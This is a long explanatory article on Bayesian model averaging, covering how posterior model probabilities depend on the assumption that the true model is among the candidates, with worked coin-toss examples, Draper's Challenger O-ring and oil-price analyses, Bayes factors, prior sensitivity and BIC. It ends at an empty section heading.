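# Bayesian model averaging and the assumption that the true model is among the candidates

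## Statistical models and the cost of trusting a single one

Bayesian model averaging (BMA) is a statistical method for drawing conclusions when several models could account for the same data. The analyst averages all the models' forecasts or estimates, weighting each model by its probability given the data. That probability comes from Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence. Economists have used BMA to weigh rival explanations of national economic growth and to forecast inflation, and medical statisticians have used it to predict which patients will survive.

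The usual derivation of the weights assumes that one of the models on the analyst's list generated the data, which statisticians call the M-closed assumption. This is hard to believe in most applied work. When it is false, the weights tend to concentrate on a single wrong model, which is much the situation that advocates of BMA wanted to avoid. Coin tossing is enough to introduce the concepts needed to explain how this happens.

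### Models, parameters and predictions

A statistical model, as Clyde and George (2004) use the term in *Model Uncertainty*, is a family of probability distributions indexed by parameters. In the simplest useful model of a coin, every toss lands heads with the same probability θ, regardless of earlier tosses. Each value of the parameter θ, from 0 to 1, gives one distribution over sequences of heads and tails, and the model is the set of all these distributions.

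A Bayesian analysis also needs a prior, a probability distribution over θ that describes what the analyst believes before any toss. Suppose the prior is uniform from 0 to 1 and ten tosses give seven heads. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior at each θ by θ⁷(1 − θ)³, the probability of the observed tosses given that θ, and rescales the product so that the total probability is one. The result, called the posterior, has a mean of 8/12, about 0.67, and puts 90% of its probability between 0.44 and 0.86. To forecast the next toss, the analyst averages θ over the posterior, which gives heads a probability of 0.67. A forecast that averages over the unknown parameter in this way is a predictive distribution.

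That 90% interval accounts only for uncertainty about θ. The analyst computed it by assuming that the tosses are independent and share a fixed θ, but the process that produced the data may be different. For example, a machine that repeats its previous result 70% of the time produces heads half the time in the long run, but in streaks that no value of θ describes. Setting θ to 0.5 matches the share of heads but not the streaks, and a million more tosses would only shrink the interval around 0.5.

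A model is misspecified when no value of its parameters makes it match the data-generating process. For the machine, we can write that process down as a probability distribution, so we can speak of a true model. It is much less clear that such a distribution exists for an economy or a human body.

### Scoring a forecast

The log score of a forecast is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what then happened. With natural logarithms, a forecast of 80% heads scores ln 0.8 = −0.22 if the coin lands heads and ln 0.2 = −1.61 if it lands tails. A forecast of 50% scores −0.69 either way. Higher scores are better, and the highest possible score is 0, for a forecast that gave a probability of 100% to what happened. Some software reverses the sign. Stata's *Introduction to Bayesian model averaging*, for example, defines the score as the negative logarithm, so lower is better. The sum of the scores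 over a run of tosses is the logarithm of the probability that the forecasts gave to the whole sequence.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average log score lost per observation by forecasting with a model instead of the true distribution. Let the coin truly land heads 80% of the time. A forecaster who uses 0.8 averages 0.8 × (−0.223) + 0.2 × (−1.609) = −0.500 per toss, one who uses 0.5 averages −0.693, and the difference, 0.193, is the divergence. For a true distribution p and a forecast q the general formula is

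KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln [p(x) / q(x)],

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes x. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p, so no fixed forecast can beat the truth on average. The order matters: if the coin is fair and the forecast is 0.8, the loss is 0.223 instead of 0.193.

For the streaky machine, the memoryless model's best setting is θ = 0.5, and its loss is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.5), or 0.082 per toss, however many tosses the analyst collects. Even small losses add up. A loss of 0.193 per toss becomes 19.3 over a hundred tosses, so the whole sequence is typically more than 200 million times as probable under the true distribution as under the forecast.

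### Picking one model and forgetting the search

Analysts rarely start with only one model. A regression predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of other variables. The analyst can include or leave out each variable, transform it, or drop an outlier, and every combination of these choices is a different model. Analysts usually try several, keep the one that fits best by some criterion, and report its estimates and intervals.

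Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues (1999), in *Bayesian model averaging*, complained that analysts who select a single model then "proceed as if the selected model had generated the data", which leads to "over-confident inferences and decisions that are more risky than one thinks ...". In their opening example, as Sroka, Lee and colleagues (2006) summarise it in *A brief overview of Bayesian Model Averaging*, a researcher searches the records of patients with cancer of the oesophagus for the best model of survival, M\*, checks that it fits, and uses it to predict how future patients will fare and to plan treatment. But a competing model, M\*\*, may also fit well and lead to different predictions, and an interval computed from M\* alone does not take M\*\* into account.

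The economist Edward Leamer argued in his 1978 book *Specification Searches* that the apparent evidence in a final equation should be discounted, and that "the greater the range of search, the greater must be the discount". Bartels (1997) quotes the passage in *Specification Uncertainty and Model Averaging* and credits the same book with the formulas for the mean and variance of an estimate averaged over several models. Leamer was also one of the five statisticians and economists behind *A Research Agenda for Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty* (1987), a funding proposal that favoured a Bayesian treatment of the problem. Its first-named author, David Draper, set out that treatment in full in 1995.

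*Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty* (Draper 1995) cites a simulation by J. L. Adams that gives some idea of how much to discount a model's fit when the model was chosen by searching. Adams generated data in which the outcome had no relation to any of the predictors, with 10 to 70 observations and 5 to 30 predictors, and ran 114 model-building strategies on them. For each final model Adams recorded the p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a fit at least that good. Because there was no relationship to find, the p-values should have averaged 0.5. Every strategy that selected variables by a stepwise search or a standard fit criterion averaged below 0.01, and the most opportunistic strategies averaged well below 0.001. Searching distorts results most in small samples with many predictors, like these. In a comment printed with the 1999 article, Draper guessed that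 the distortion would be small with tens of thousands of observations and a few dozen predictors.

Draper split a model into its structure, such as the shape of a curve or the list of variables, and its parameters. Standard practice fixes the structure and then allows only for uncertainty about the parameters. In Bayesian terms, an analyst who settles on one structure S\* has looked at the data and then chosen a prior that gives S\* probability one and every alternative probability zero. Further data cannot raise the probability of those alternatives above zero.

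The remedy is to average over the structures. Sroka and colleagues date the first mention of combining models to 1963, its use in economic forecasting to 1969, and the basic paradigm of BMA to 1978, the year of Leamer's book. For a long time, the sums and integrals took too much computation for routine use. Clyde and George attribute the field's rapid growth in the 1990s largely to Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that approximate a posterior by random sampling instead of computing it exactly.

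### Six models of the Challenger's O-rings

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after its launch on January 28, 1986, because a joint in one of its booster rockets failed. Each shuttle had six such joints, sealed with rubber O-rings. The night before the launch, engineers and managers had discussed whether cold would make the seals more likely to fail. The forecast was 31°F, just below freezing, and no shuttle had launched below 53°F. The available evidence came from 23 earlier flights, which provided 138 observations, one per joint per flight, of whether the primary O-ring had eroded.

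Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley analysed those records in 1989. They tried several models and settled on a logistic regression, an S-shaped curve that turns temperature into a probability. They estimated the probability of erosion in a given joint at 31°F as 0.88 on average, with a 90% interval from 0.5 to 1. Draper noticed that their sensitivity checks had produced other reasonable models, and fitted six. Three used temperature alone, with slightly different S-shaped curves (logit, probit and complementary log-log). Two added a term to the logit curve, either the square of temperature or the pressure at which crews tested the joints for leaks. The sixth assumed that temperature had no effect, as some people involved in the launch decision had concluded.

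| Model | Mean chance of erosion at 31°F | Probability of the model given the data |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, complementary log-log curve | 0.97 | 0.28 |
| Temperature, logit curve | 0.90 | 0.29 |
| Temperature, probit curve | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Temperature and test pressure, logit curve | 0.88 | 0.06 |
| Temperature and its square, logit curve | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| No effect of temperature | 0.05 | 0.005 |

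The first five models give almost the same curve between 53°F and the warmest launches, and all of them fit the record well. The values in the last column, which Draper computed with equal prior probabilities for the six models, are nearly equal for the first three. The two models with an extra term score lower chiefly because the calculation penalizes an additional parameter. Yet at 31°F the five well-fitting models give means from 0.54 to 0.97. The mean of 0.54 comes from a posterior so spread out, with most of its mass near 0 or near 1, that it gives almost no information about erosion at that temperature. Data from warm launches cannot distinguish these curves where they diverge, and an analyst who reports only the logit curve hides this uncertainty.

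Averaging the six models left the mean at 0.88 and widened the 90% interval to between 0.33 and 1. The variance was 0.047, more than twice that of the logit model alone, and disagreement between the models accounted for a little under 30% of it. Draper calculated that the 1989 estimate was as precise as if engineers had observed about three joints at 31°F, and the averaged estimate as precise as if they had observed about one. They had observed none at that temperature, so even the averaged estimate seems too precise. Both analyses made the launch look unacceptably dangerous, so the practical advice stayed the same.

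In other cases the choice of model decides the answer. Steel (2019), in *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics*, cites work on whether capital punishment deters murder, in which estimates ranged from 20.9 lives saved per execution to 63.6 lost, depending on the assumptions. Steel allows that selecting one model may be right when the question is which model is true and the list is known to contain it. But the effect of an execution on murders, like next year's inflation, does not depend on which model a researcher prefers, and Steel sees no reason to estimate such quantities from a single model.

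In Draper's other example, the interval can be checked against the actual outcome. In 1980 the Energy Modeling Forum at Stanford University ran ten econometric models of the world oil price under twelve scenarios, including a reference case. Averaging the ten models under the reference case gives a 1986 price of about $39 a barrel, with a 90% range of $27 to $51, but the actual price was about $13. Other forecasters had published similar figures, and by one estimate governments and companies invested $500 billion based on such forecasts.

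Draper redid the forecast with all twelve scenarios, weighting them by judgement because there were no data to set the weights, and added an allowance for ordinary forecasting error. The 90% range grew to between $20 and $92. Draper argued that $13 could no longer be ruled out, and that anyone who had used this forecast would have hedged more. That is fair, but the averaged forecast's probability of a price of $14 or less was still only about 1%.

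## How Bayes' theorem gives each model a probability

Draper calculated probabilities for the six O-ring models with Bayes' theorem, the same theorem that turns a uniform prior and seven heads into a posterior for θ. It applies to whole models as well as to the parameters inside them. The analyst supplies a list of candidate models, M1 to MK, a prior probability for each model, and a prior distribution for the parameters within each model. The theorem then combines these with the data to give each model a posterior probability, but the last step of the derivation assumes that the true model is among the candidates.

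### The derivation

Let Mk be any model on the list, θk its parameters and D the data. Suppose that someone picks a model at random according to the prior probabilities, then draws parameter values from that model's prior, then generates data from the result. The probability of getting this model, these parameter values and exactly the observed data is a product of three factors:

p(Mk, θk, D) = p(Mk) × p(θk | Mk) × p(D | θk, Mk).

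The vertical bar means "given". The last factor is the likelihood, which for seven heads in ten tosses was θ⁷(1 − θ)³.

To compare models, the analyst needs to remove the unknown θk, and does so by adding up the product over every value θk could take. For a continuous parameter the sum is an integral:

p(Mk, D) = p(Mk) × p(D | Mk), where p(D | Mk) = ∫ p(D | θk, Mk) p(θk | Mk) dθk.

The marginal likelihood, p(D | Mk), is the probability (or probability density, for continuous data) of the observed data under model Mk, averaged over the model's parameters and weighted by their prior. Kass and Raftery (1995), in their standard review *Bayes Factors*, describe it as a prediction "calculated before any data became available". Because it is an average rather than a maximum, parameter values that fit badly lower it in proportion to their prior probability.

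Bayes' theorem then divides by the overall probability of the data:

p(Mk | D) = p(Mk) p(D | Mk) / p(D), where p(D) = p(M1) p(D | M1) + … + p(MK) p(D | MK).

The M-closed assumption enters through that denominator, p(D). Summing over the listed models gives p(D) only if they cover every way the data could have arisen. If an analyst reserved some probability for a process outside the list, the sum would need another term, which the analyst could not compute without writing the process down as a model. Leaving the term out amounts to giving every unlisted process a probability of zero, so the posterior model probabilities add up to 1 whatever produced the data.

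Advocates of BMA state this condition openly. Raftery, Painter and Volinsky (2005), in *BMA*, the guide to a widely available software package, define a model's weight as the probability that it is correct, "given that one of the models considered is correct". Eicher, Papageorgiou and Raftery (2011), in *Default Priors and Predictive Performance in Bayesian Model Averaging*, attach the same condition to the prior probabilities. The condition is easy to miss, though, because the software's summary tables label the weights only "post prob".

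When an analyst compares only two models, the denominator cancels, and what remains is

posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds.

The Bayes factor between two models is the ratio of their marginal likelihoods. The physicist Harold Jeffreys developed the method in the 1930s, and the statistician I. J. Good, who apparently coined the name, credited Alan Turing with inventing it independently. Adding or removing a third model changes the two models' posterior probabilities but not the Bayes factor between them.

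Dividing by p(D) also discards information. *Improving the Accuracy of Amortized Model Comparison with Self-Consistency* (2025) points out that the marginal likelihoods determine the Bayes factors and posterior probabilities but cannot be recovered from them. If every model's marginal likelihood were a thousand times smaller, the posterior probabilities would be the same, so they do not show whether the best model on the list is any good.

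### Fifteen heads, then five tails

Suppose that twenty tosses of a coin give fifteen heads and then five tails, and that there are two candidate models. Under M1 the coin is fair. Under M2 the coin has a fixed but unknown probability θ of landing heads, with a uniform prior from 0 to 1.

M1 has no unknown parameter, so its marginal likelihood is simply the probability of this exact sequence from a fair coin, (1/2)²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. For M2 the calculation averages over θ:

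p(D | M2) = ∫ θ¹⁵(1 − θ)⁵ dθ = (15! × 5!) / 21! = 1 / 325,584.

The Bayes factor for M2 over M1 is 1,048,576 / 325,584, or about 3.2. If the analyst thought the two models equally probable beforehand, the posterior probability of M2 is 3.22 / (1 + 3.22), or 0.76, and that of M1 is 0.24. An analyst who was 90% sure beforehand that the coin was fair would be 74% sure afterward.

Jeffreys proposed a verbal scale for Bayes factors, on which anything below about 3.2 is "not worth more than a bare mention", 3.2 to 10 is substantial evidence, 10 to 100 is strong and more than 100 is decisive. The Bayes factor in the coin example is almost exactly 3.2. The categories only reflect habits of scientific judgement. Kass and Raftery prefer slightly different cut-offs, and mention an argument that forensic evidence should reach odds of 1,000 before it can convict someone on its own.

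Multiplying M2's forecasts for each toss gives the same number and does not require either model to be true. M2 starts with a uniform prior, so its forecast for the first toss is 1/2. After one head its forecast of another is 2/3, after two heads 3/4, and so on, and the product for the fifteen heads is 1/16. M2 then forecasts tails with a probability of only 1/17, and the five tails contribute 1/17 × 2/18 × 3/19 × 4/20 × 5/21. The product for all twenty tosses is 1/325,584. The logarithm of a marginal likelihood is therefore the model's total log score when it forecasts each observation from the earlier ones. M2 scores −12.69 over the twenty tosses and M1 scores −13.86. The difference, 1.17, is the logarithm of the Bayes factor.

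Kass and Raftery value this reading because the Bayes factor then measures which model predicted better, without the analyst having to assume that either is correct. But turning that comparison into a probability of 0.76 still requires the denominator in Bayes' theorem, which assumes that M1 and M2 are the only possibilities. They are not, since neither allows the coin to change partway through the tosses.

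After fifteen heads, the Bayes factor for M2 was 2,048, a value Jeffreys would have called decisive, but after five tails it had fallen to 3.2. M1 and M2 both ignore the order of the tosses, so any other arrangement of fifteen heads and five tails would have given the same final Bayes factor.

### Why the prior inside each model matters

The twenty tosses fit best at θ = 0.75, where the sequence is 13.7 times as probable as it is with a fair coin. M2's Bayes factor is only 3.2 because M2 also spreads prior probability over values such as 0.2 and 0.4, which make fifteen heads very improbable. The marginal likelihood therefore penalizes flexibility without an explicit penalty term for extra parameters. Draper's two O-ring models with an additional term ranked below the simpler curves for the same reason.

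The size of the penalty depends on the prior. Suppose another analyst knows that the coin, if biased, favours heads, and so gives M2 a uniform prior from 0.5 to 1. This doubles the prior density on that range from 1 to 2. Values below 0.5 contributed only 1.3% of the original integral, so the marginal likelihood almost doubles.

| M2's prior for θ | M2's forecast of heads on the next toss | Bayes factor for M2 over M1 | Posterior probability of M2 |
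|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.727 | 3.2 | 0.76 |
| Uniform from 0.5 to 1 | 0.731 | 6.4 | 0.86 |
| Fixed at 0.75 | 0.750 | 13.7 | 0.93 |

The bottom row is included because its prior gives the largest Bayes factor that any prior for θ could produce, though no analyst could honestly choose that prior before seeing the tosses. The two uniform priors are both defensible, and within M2 they give nearly the same forecast for the next toss (0.727 and 0.731), but the odds they give in favour of M2 differ by a factor of nearly two.

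An approximation known as Laplace's method explains this. When the data are informative, the likelihood is a narrow peak around the best-fitting value θ̂, and for a single parameter the integral is roughly the height of the peak times its width times the prior density there:

p(D | M) ≈ p(D | θ̂, M) × √(2π) σ × p(θ̂ | M),

where σ is the standard error of the estimate. For the coin, σ is 0.097 and the approximation gives a Bayes factor of 3.3 with the uniform prior, against the exact 3.2. The posterior for θ inside a model depends only on the shape of the prior near the peak. If the prior is flat there, its height cancels when the analyst rescales the posterior to a total of one. In the marginal likelihood nothing cancels the height, and collecting more data does not remove it.

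The prior matters less with more data in a comparison like this one. With 150 heads in 200 tosses, the Bayes factor for M2 would be about 18 billion under the wider prior and 35 billion under the narrower one, and the difference would not matter. The prior decides the outcome when the evidence is moderate, as with twenty tosses, or when the prior is extremely wide.

Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, give an example of a very wide prior. A parameter has a normal prior centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 10, and the data put its value somewhere between −1 and 1. The prior is practically flat over that range, so raising the standard deviation to 100 or 1,000 would barely move the estimate. But the prior density near 0 would fall from 0.04 to 0.004 or 0.0004, and the model's odds relative to its rivals would fall by a factor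 of roughly 10 or 100. If the model had one rival and a probability of 0.5, its probability would drop to 0.09 or 0.01.

A very vague prior on a model's parameters counts heavily against that model, even if the analyst chose it to appear neutral. As the prior on a more complex model's extra parameters becomes infinitely wide, the simpler model wins whatever the data are, a result that statisticians call Bartlett's paradox. An analyst who thinks hard about the prior for a favoured model but accepts a vague default for its competitor has tilted the comparison toward the favoured model before seeing any data.

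An improper prior, such as a constant over the whole number line, has infinite total probability. Improper priors often work well for estimating a parameter, because their arbitrary scaling constant cancels. In a Bayes factor the constant does not cancel unless the same parameter appears in both models, so the result can be any positive number. Daniel Simpson explained the problem intuitively in a blog post. A prior and a likelihood together describe a way to generate new data, and the marginal likelihood is the density this process gives to the observed data. An improper prior does not define such a process, because nobody can draw a parameter value from it. The same reasoning explains why the marginal likelihood depends on the whole prior, including absurd values far from the data. One repair is to use part of the data to turn the improper prior into a proper one, then compute the Bayes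 factor from the rest.

One can see the dependence on priors as a virtue. Bartoš, Marsman and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios*, treat the prior as part of the model, so changing the prior changes the question and should change the answer. An example in Kass and Raftery's review fits this view. It tests whether Vinnie Johnson, a basketball player with a reputation for streaks, really had hot and cold days. One model gave him the same chance of scoring on every shot in 380 games, and the other let his chance vary from game to game. The result depended on how much variation the second model assumed. With a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points, the evidence favoured constant ability by about 6 to 1, and with 4.9 points, by about 59 to 1. Each figure is a sensible answer to a precise question. But BMA needs a single set of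 weights, and most analysts have no particular reason to prefer one of these alternatives.

The choice of prior also matters less when the models have similar parameters. Kass and Raftery compared the S-shaped logit and complementary log-log curves from the O-ring analysis, using records of whether 441 Irish pupils finished secondary education. The Bayes factor was 3.7 in favour of the complementary log-log curve, and it varied by less than 0.02 across all the priors they considered. Priors matter most when one model has a parameter that another lacks, as is usual when an analyst is choosing variables for a regression.

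### An approximation without explicit priors

Many analysts avoid the choice by using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Gideon Schwarz derived in 1978 as a large-sample approximation. For a model with d parameters and n observations,

BIC = −2 ln p(D | θ̂, M) + d ln n,

and exp(−BIC/2) stands in for the marginal likelihood. Standard software already reports the maximum of the likelihood, so the calculation needs no integral and no prior for the parameters. For the twenty tosses BIC is 27.7 for M1 and 25.5 for M2. The implied Bayes factor is 3.06 and M2's probability is 0.75, very close to the exact 0.76.

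The good agreement is partly luck. BIC omits the prior density from Laplace's approximation, which has much the same effect as using a normal prior that is centred on the estimate and carries as much information as a single observation. This prior's standard deviation is σ√n, so its height times the width of the likelihood's peak is 1/√n, which gives the ln n penalty. For the coin, its density at θ = 0.75 is 0.92, close to the uniform prior's density of 1. With the narrower prior from 0.5 to 1, BIC is wrong by a factor of two, and it would still be wrong by about that much after a million tosses.

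Kass and Raftery note that the relative error of the BIC approximation to the Bayes factor does not vanish even in very large samples, although on a logarithmic scale a fixed error becomes unimportant as the evidence accumulates. They warn that BIC can be very poor when the models differ by many parameters, citing an example with 115. The sample size n can also be ambiguous. In a study of survival times, for example, one recommendation is to count the deaths and not the patients.

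Eicher and colleagues tested whether this implicit prior is a reasonable default. They compared twelve priors for regression on two simulated datasets and a dataset about national economic growth, which had 41 candidate explanatory variables and therefore about two trillion possible models. They judged each prior by how well the averaged model predicted held-out data. The single-observation prior, combined with equal prior probabilities for all models, generally did best. Using it also led to the largest number of variables being identified as determinants of growth, so a researcher's conclusion about what drives growth depended partly on a technical default. Critics of the single-observation prior object that it uses the data twice because it is centred on the estimate. Eicher and colleagues reply that it approximates the knowledge of someone who knows only a little about the problem.

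BIC weights remain common. *Estimation, inference and model selection for jump regression models* (2026) describes the usual practice as avoiding the parameter priors and treating all models as equally probable. *Effects of interviewers on response to income and wealth items* (2026) presents weights from BIC alongside weights from Akaike's information criterion (AIC), which penalizes each parameter by 2 instead of ln n. For the coin, AIC would raise the weight of M2 to 0.83. Analysts using these methods don't have to specify a prior, but by picking one method over the other they still choose how much to penalize flexibility.

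### Varying the priors, and varying the list

The direct way to deal with sensitivity to the prior is to recompute the Bayes factor under a range of priors and report how much it changes. This used to require refitting the model for every prior, which can take days for complicated models. Bartoš and colleagues developed a method that needs only one additional fit, and tried it on nine experiments that the psychologist Daryl Bem published in 2011 as evidence of precognition, the ability to sense future events.

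They had four candidate models. The effect was either present or absent, and its size either varied between experiments or did not. To measure the evidence for an effect, they added up the marginal likelihoods of the models that include it, weighted by prior probability, and divided by the same total for the models that do not. They then varied the standard deviation of the prior for the effect's size from 0 to 2. Over almost the whole range, the ratio was more than 100 in favour of precognition. Starting from even odds, this gives precognition a probability above 0.99, and the result is robust by the usual test.

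Bartoš and colleagues repeated the calculation on the same data with a longer list of models. They combined each of the four models with nine assumptions about publication bias, the tendency for studies with positive results to be published more often than others. One of the nine assumptions was no bias, so the list of 36 still included the original four. The ratio was now close to 1 or below it, again for every prior they tried. In the four-model calculation, every alternative to chance was a form of precognition, because the denominator had no term for selective reporting.

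## What averaging over models does, and when it is optimal

Once each model on the list has a posterior probability, BMA uses these probabilities as weights. Let Δ be any quantity that every candidate model can estimate or predict, such as the chance of heads on the next toss or the number of years a patient will live. Its averaged posterior distribution is

p(Δ | D) = p(Δ | M1, D) p(M1 | D) + … + p(Δ | MK, D) p(MK | D).

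Each term is the distribution of Δ under one fitted model, multiplied by that model's posterior probability. The formula is the ordinary rule for averaging over an unknown, here the model. It requires only the assumptions behind the weights, including the M-closed assumption.

Δ should mean the same thing under every model. A future observation always does, but a regression coefficient may not, because it measures the effect of one variable with the model's other variables held fixed, and those variables differ from model to model.

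### The averaged estimate and its variance

Write wk for the posterior probability of model Mk, Δ̂k for its estimate and Vk for the variance of Δ under it. The averaged estimate and variance are

Δ̂ = Σ wk Δ̂k,

Var(Δ | D) = Σ wk Vk + Σ wk (Δ̂k − Δ̂)².

The first sum in the variance is the average uncertainty within the models, and the second measures how much their estimates disagree. An analyst who selects one model reports only that model's Vk and leaves out the second sum.

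For the coin that gave fifteen heads and then five tails, the weights were 0.237 for M1 (a fair coin) and 0.763 for M2 (an unknown θ with a uniform prior). The averaged estimate of θ is 0.237 × 0.5 + 0.763 × 0.727 = 0.673. The variance of θ is 0 under M1 and 0.0086 under M2, for a weighted average of 0.0066. The difference between the two models' estimates adds 0.237 × (0.5 − 0.673)² + 0.763 × (0.727 − 0.673)² = 0.0093. The total variance is 0.0159, so the standard deviation is 0.126.

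| Basis for the estimate | Estimate of θ | Standard deviation | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 alone | 0.500 | 0 | 0.5 exactly |
| M2 alone | 0.727 | 0.093 | 0.56 to 0.87 |
| Average of the two | 0.673 | 0.126 | 0.50 to 0.86 |

Disagreement accounts for 59% of the averaged variance here, compared with a little under 30% in the O-ring analysis. An analyst who picks M2 as the more probable model and quotes its interval has ruled out a fair coin, although a fair coin still has a probability of 0.24. Campbell and Gustafson (2022) address this kind of conflict in *Bayes factors and posterior estimation*. Replying to several researchers who had claimed that Bayes factors can contradict Bayesian estimates, they argue that the contradiction disappears if the analyst keeps the same priors throughout. They recommend that anyone who reports a Bayes factor for two models also report estimates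 that allow for uncertainty about which model is correct.

The averaged distribution of θ has 24% of its probability at exactly 0.5 and the rest in a smooth hump around 0.73. A mean and a standard deviation describe this shape poorly, and the mean, 0.673, is not the most probable value under either model.

The averaged estimate always lies between the lowest and highest of the models' estimates. Averaging can therefore cancel errors in different directions, but it cannot correct an error that all the models share. The ten oil-price models all forecast too high a price for 1986 under the reference scenario, so no choice of weights would have brought their average down to $13.

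### Too many models to add up

A regression with 15 optional variables has 2¹⁵ = 32,768 candidate models, and other families grow much faster. Madigan and Raftery (1991), in *Model Selection and Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Graphical Models*, calculated that ten variables can form about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ of the causal networks they were studying. They proposed averaging over a much smaller set, a method known as Occam's window. In their examples, they first dropped every model less than a twentieth as probable as the best one, then every model that contained a simpler model with a higher probability. Wang, in the lecture notes *第十一章 贝叶斯模型平均*, applies these rules to a well-known dataset on crime in 47 US states, with 15 explanatory variables. The first rule leaves 51 models, and the two together leave 14.

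Madigan and Raftery argued that the full sum is itself flawed, because scientists discard theories that predict far worse than their competitors, so they did not regard Occam's window as a computational shortcut. In his comment on the article by Hoeting and colleagues, Edward George objected that the surviving models may be unrepresentative. If a large group of similar models shares a substantial probability, each member may be too improbable to survive, and the average then loses the whole group. Occam's window also makes the M-closed assumption stricter, since the true model must be among the few that remain. The main alternative is a Markov chain that moves among the candidate models and visits each in proportion to its posterior probability.

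### Why the average has the best expected log score

The main theoretical argument for BMA is that its forecasts have a better expected log score than those of any single candidate model. Fragoso and Louzada (2015) credit the result, which has a short proof, to Madigan and Raftery's 1994 paper, the published version of their report. Kaplan (2021), in *On the Quantification of Model Uncertainty*, attributes BMA's popularity across many fields to this result.

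Let p̄(y) be the probability that BMA gives to a future observation y, and pj(y) the probability that model Mj gives to it. Suppose that y really does follow the distribution p̄. The expected log score of the average is then Σ p̄(y) ln p̄(y), the expected log score of Mj is Σ p̄(y) ln pj(y), and the difference is

Σ p̄(y) ln [p̄(y) / pj(y)] = KL(p̄‖pj).

This is a KL divergence, so it cannot be negative. The reason is that ln x is never greater than x − 1. Applying this to x = pj(y)/p̄(y) gives

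−KL(p̄‖pj) = Σ p̄(y) ln [pj(y) / p̄(y)] ≤ Σ p̄(y) [pj(y) / p̄(y) − 1] = Σ pj(y) − Σ p̄(y) = 0.

The two scores are equal only if Mj and the average give identical forecasts.

The proof does not require pj to be a model on the list, so under the same supposition p̄ beats every other forecast, including an average of the same models with different weights. Yao (2019), in *Bayesian Aggregation*, makes this point about stacking, which chooses the weights that make the combined forecast do best. If the analyst judges forecasts by the BMA distribution, stacking gives the posterior model probabilities as weights.

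All of this assumes that y follows p̄. It does if the data came from the random process behind the weights, which draws a model, then its parameters, then the data. If we repeated that process many times and kept only the cases that produced exactly the observed data, the next observation would follow p̄ across those cases, and the model average would have the best mean log score. In any particular case, one of the models may do better.

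To illustrate the difference with the coin, the table gives the expected log score for the next toss when M1 is true, when M2 is true, and when the two cases are weighted by their posterior probabilities.

| Forecast | If M1 is true | If M2 is true | Weighted 0.24 and 0.76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 (50% heads) | −0.693 | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| M2 (72.7% heads) | −0.809 | −0.586 | −0.639 |
| BMA (67.3% heads) | −0.757 | −0.593 | −0.632 |

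BMA ranks second whichever model is true, but first overall. Compared with using M2, averaging does only 0.007 worse if M2 is true and 0.052 better if M1 is true. BMA is therefore a hedge, and by the theorem it is the best hedge if the odds are right. Its overall gain over M2 is small, at 0.007 per toss.

If the odds are wrong, the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose that the coin changed after the fifteenth toss, which neither model allows, and now lands heads 20% of the time. The average log score on the next toss is then −0.69 for M1, −0.97 for BMA and −1.10 for M2. BMA does worse than M1 here, and the proof does not rule this out.

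The priors inside the models must also be right, which Yao notes is a stronger condition than having the true model on the list. The prior for a parameter has to match the population the actual value came from. In the coin example, the theorem applies if the coin comes from a factory where half the coins are fair and the others have θ spread evenly from 0 to 1. If the other half all favoured heads, with θ spread evenly from 0.5 to 1, M2 should have a weight of 0.86 instead of 0.76, and the best forecast would be 0.70 instead of 0.67. Both factories satisfy the M-closed assumption, but the analyst's forecast of 0.67 is optimal only for the first.

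Similar results hold for other measures of success, under the same conditions. To minimize the squared error of a point forecast, an analyst should use the mean of the predictive distribution, which Kaplan identifies with the BMA mean when the true model is among the candidates. If the only aim is to name the true model, Yao shows that the best choice is the model with the highest posterior probability, so the analyst should select a model instead of averaging. If the aim is to forecast with a single model, Kaplan points out that with more than two candidates, the model whose forecasts are closest to the average may not be the most probable one.

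### What happens as data accumulate

When the true model is among the candidates, its posterior probability tends to 1 as the sample size grows, a property called consistency. The rate depends on what kinds of models the other candidates are.

Some rival models cannot match the data-generating process at any parameter value. On average, each observation lowers such a model's log-likelihood relative to the truth by at least its smallest KL divergence from the truth, so its posterior probability shrinks exponentially. If a coin with θ = 0.8 gives 80 heads in 100 tosses, the Bayes factor for M2 over M1 is about 23 million.

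Other rivals contain the true distribution as a special case. If the coin is fair, M2 can match it by setting θ to 0.5, and the data favour M1 only because M2's prior is spread over other values. The Bayes factor for M1 grows with the square root of the sample size. In the best case for M1, where exactly half the tosses land heads, it is 8 after 100 tosses, 80 after 10,000 and about 800 after a million. Starting from even odds, the corresponding probabilities of M1 are 0.89, 0.988 and 0.999. Here the "true model" means the simplest one that contains the truth, and even a very large sample may leave some probability on a needlessly flexible rival.

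Consistency requires that the analyst give the true model a prior probability above zero, and that the prior within that model cover the true parameter values. Some default priors also produce odd results in small samples. The g-prior, a popular default for regression, uses a single number g to set the expected size of all the coefficients. Clyde and George point out that for a fixed sample size and g, the Bayes factor in favour of a regression has an upper limit, however well the regression fits. With five observations that lie exactly on a sloping line and g equal to 5, the Bayes factor for a slope over no slope is only 14.7.

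Under consistency, one model eventually gets nearly all the posterior probability. BMA then gives that model's forecasts, and the disagreement term in the variance vanishes. If the model is true, nothing is lost. Averaging helps earlier, when the data cannot yet separate the candidates. Le and Clarke (2022), in *Model Averaging Is Asymptotically Better Than Model Selection For Prediction*, studied six kinds of averaging, including BMA and stacking, and found conditions under which each eventually predicts at least as well as any of its components. Neither consistency nor this result guarantees good forecasts at a given sample size, and BMA has done badly in a simulation even when the true model was among the candidates.

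### Tests on liver patients and body fat

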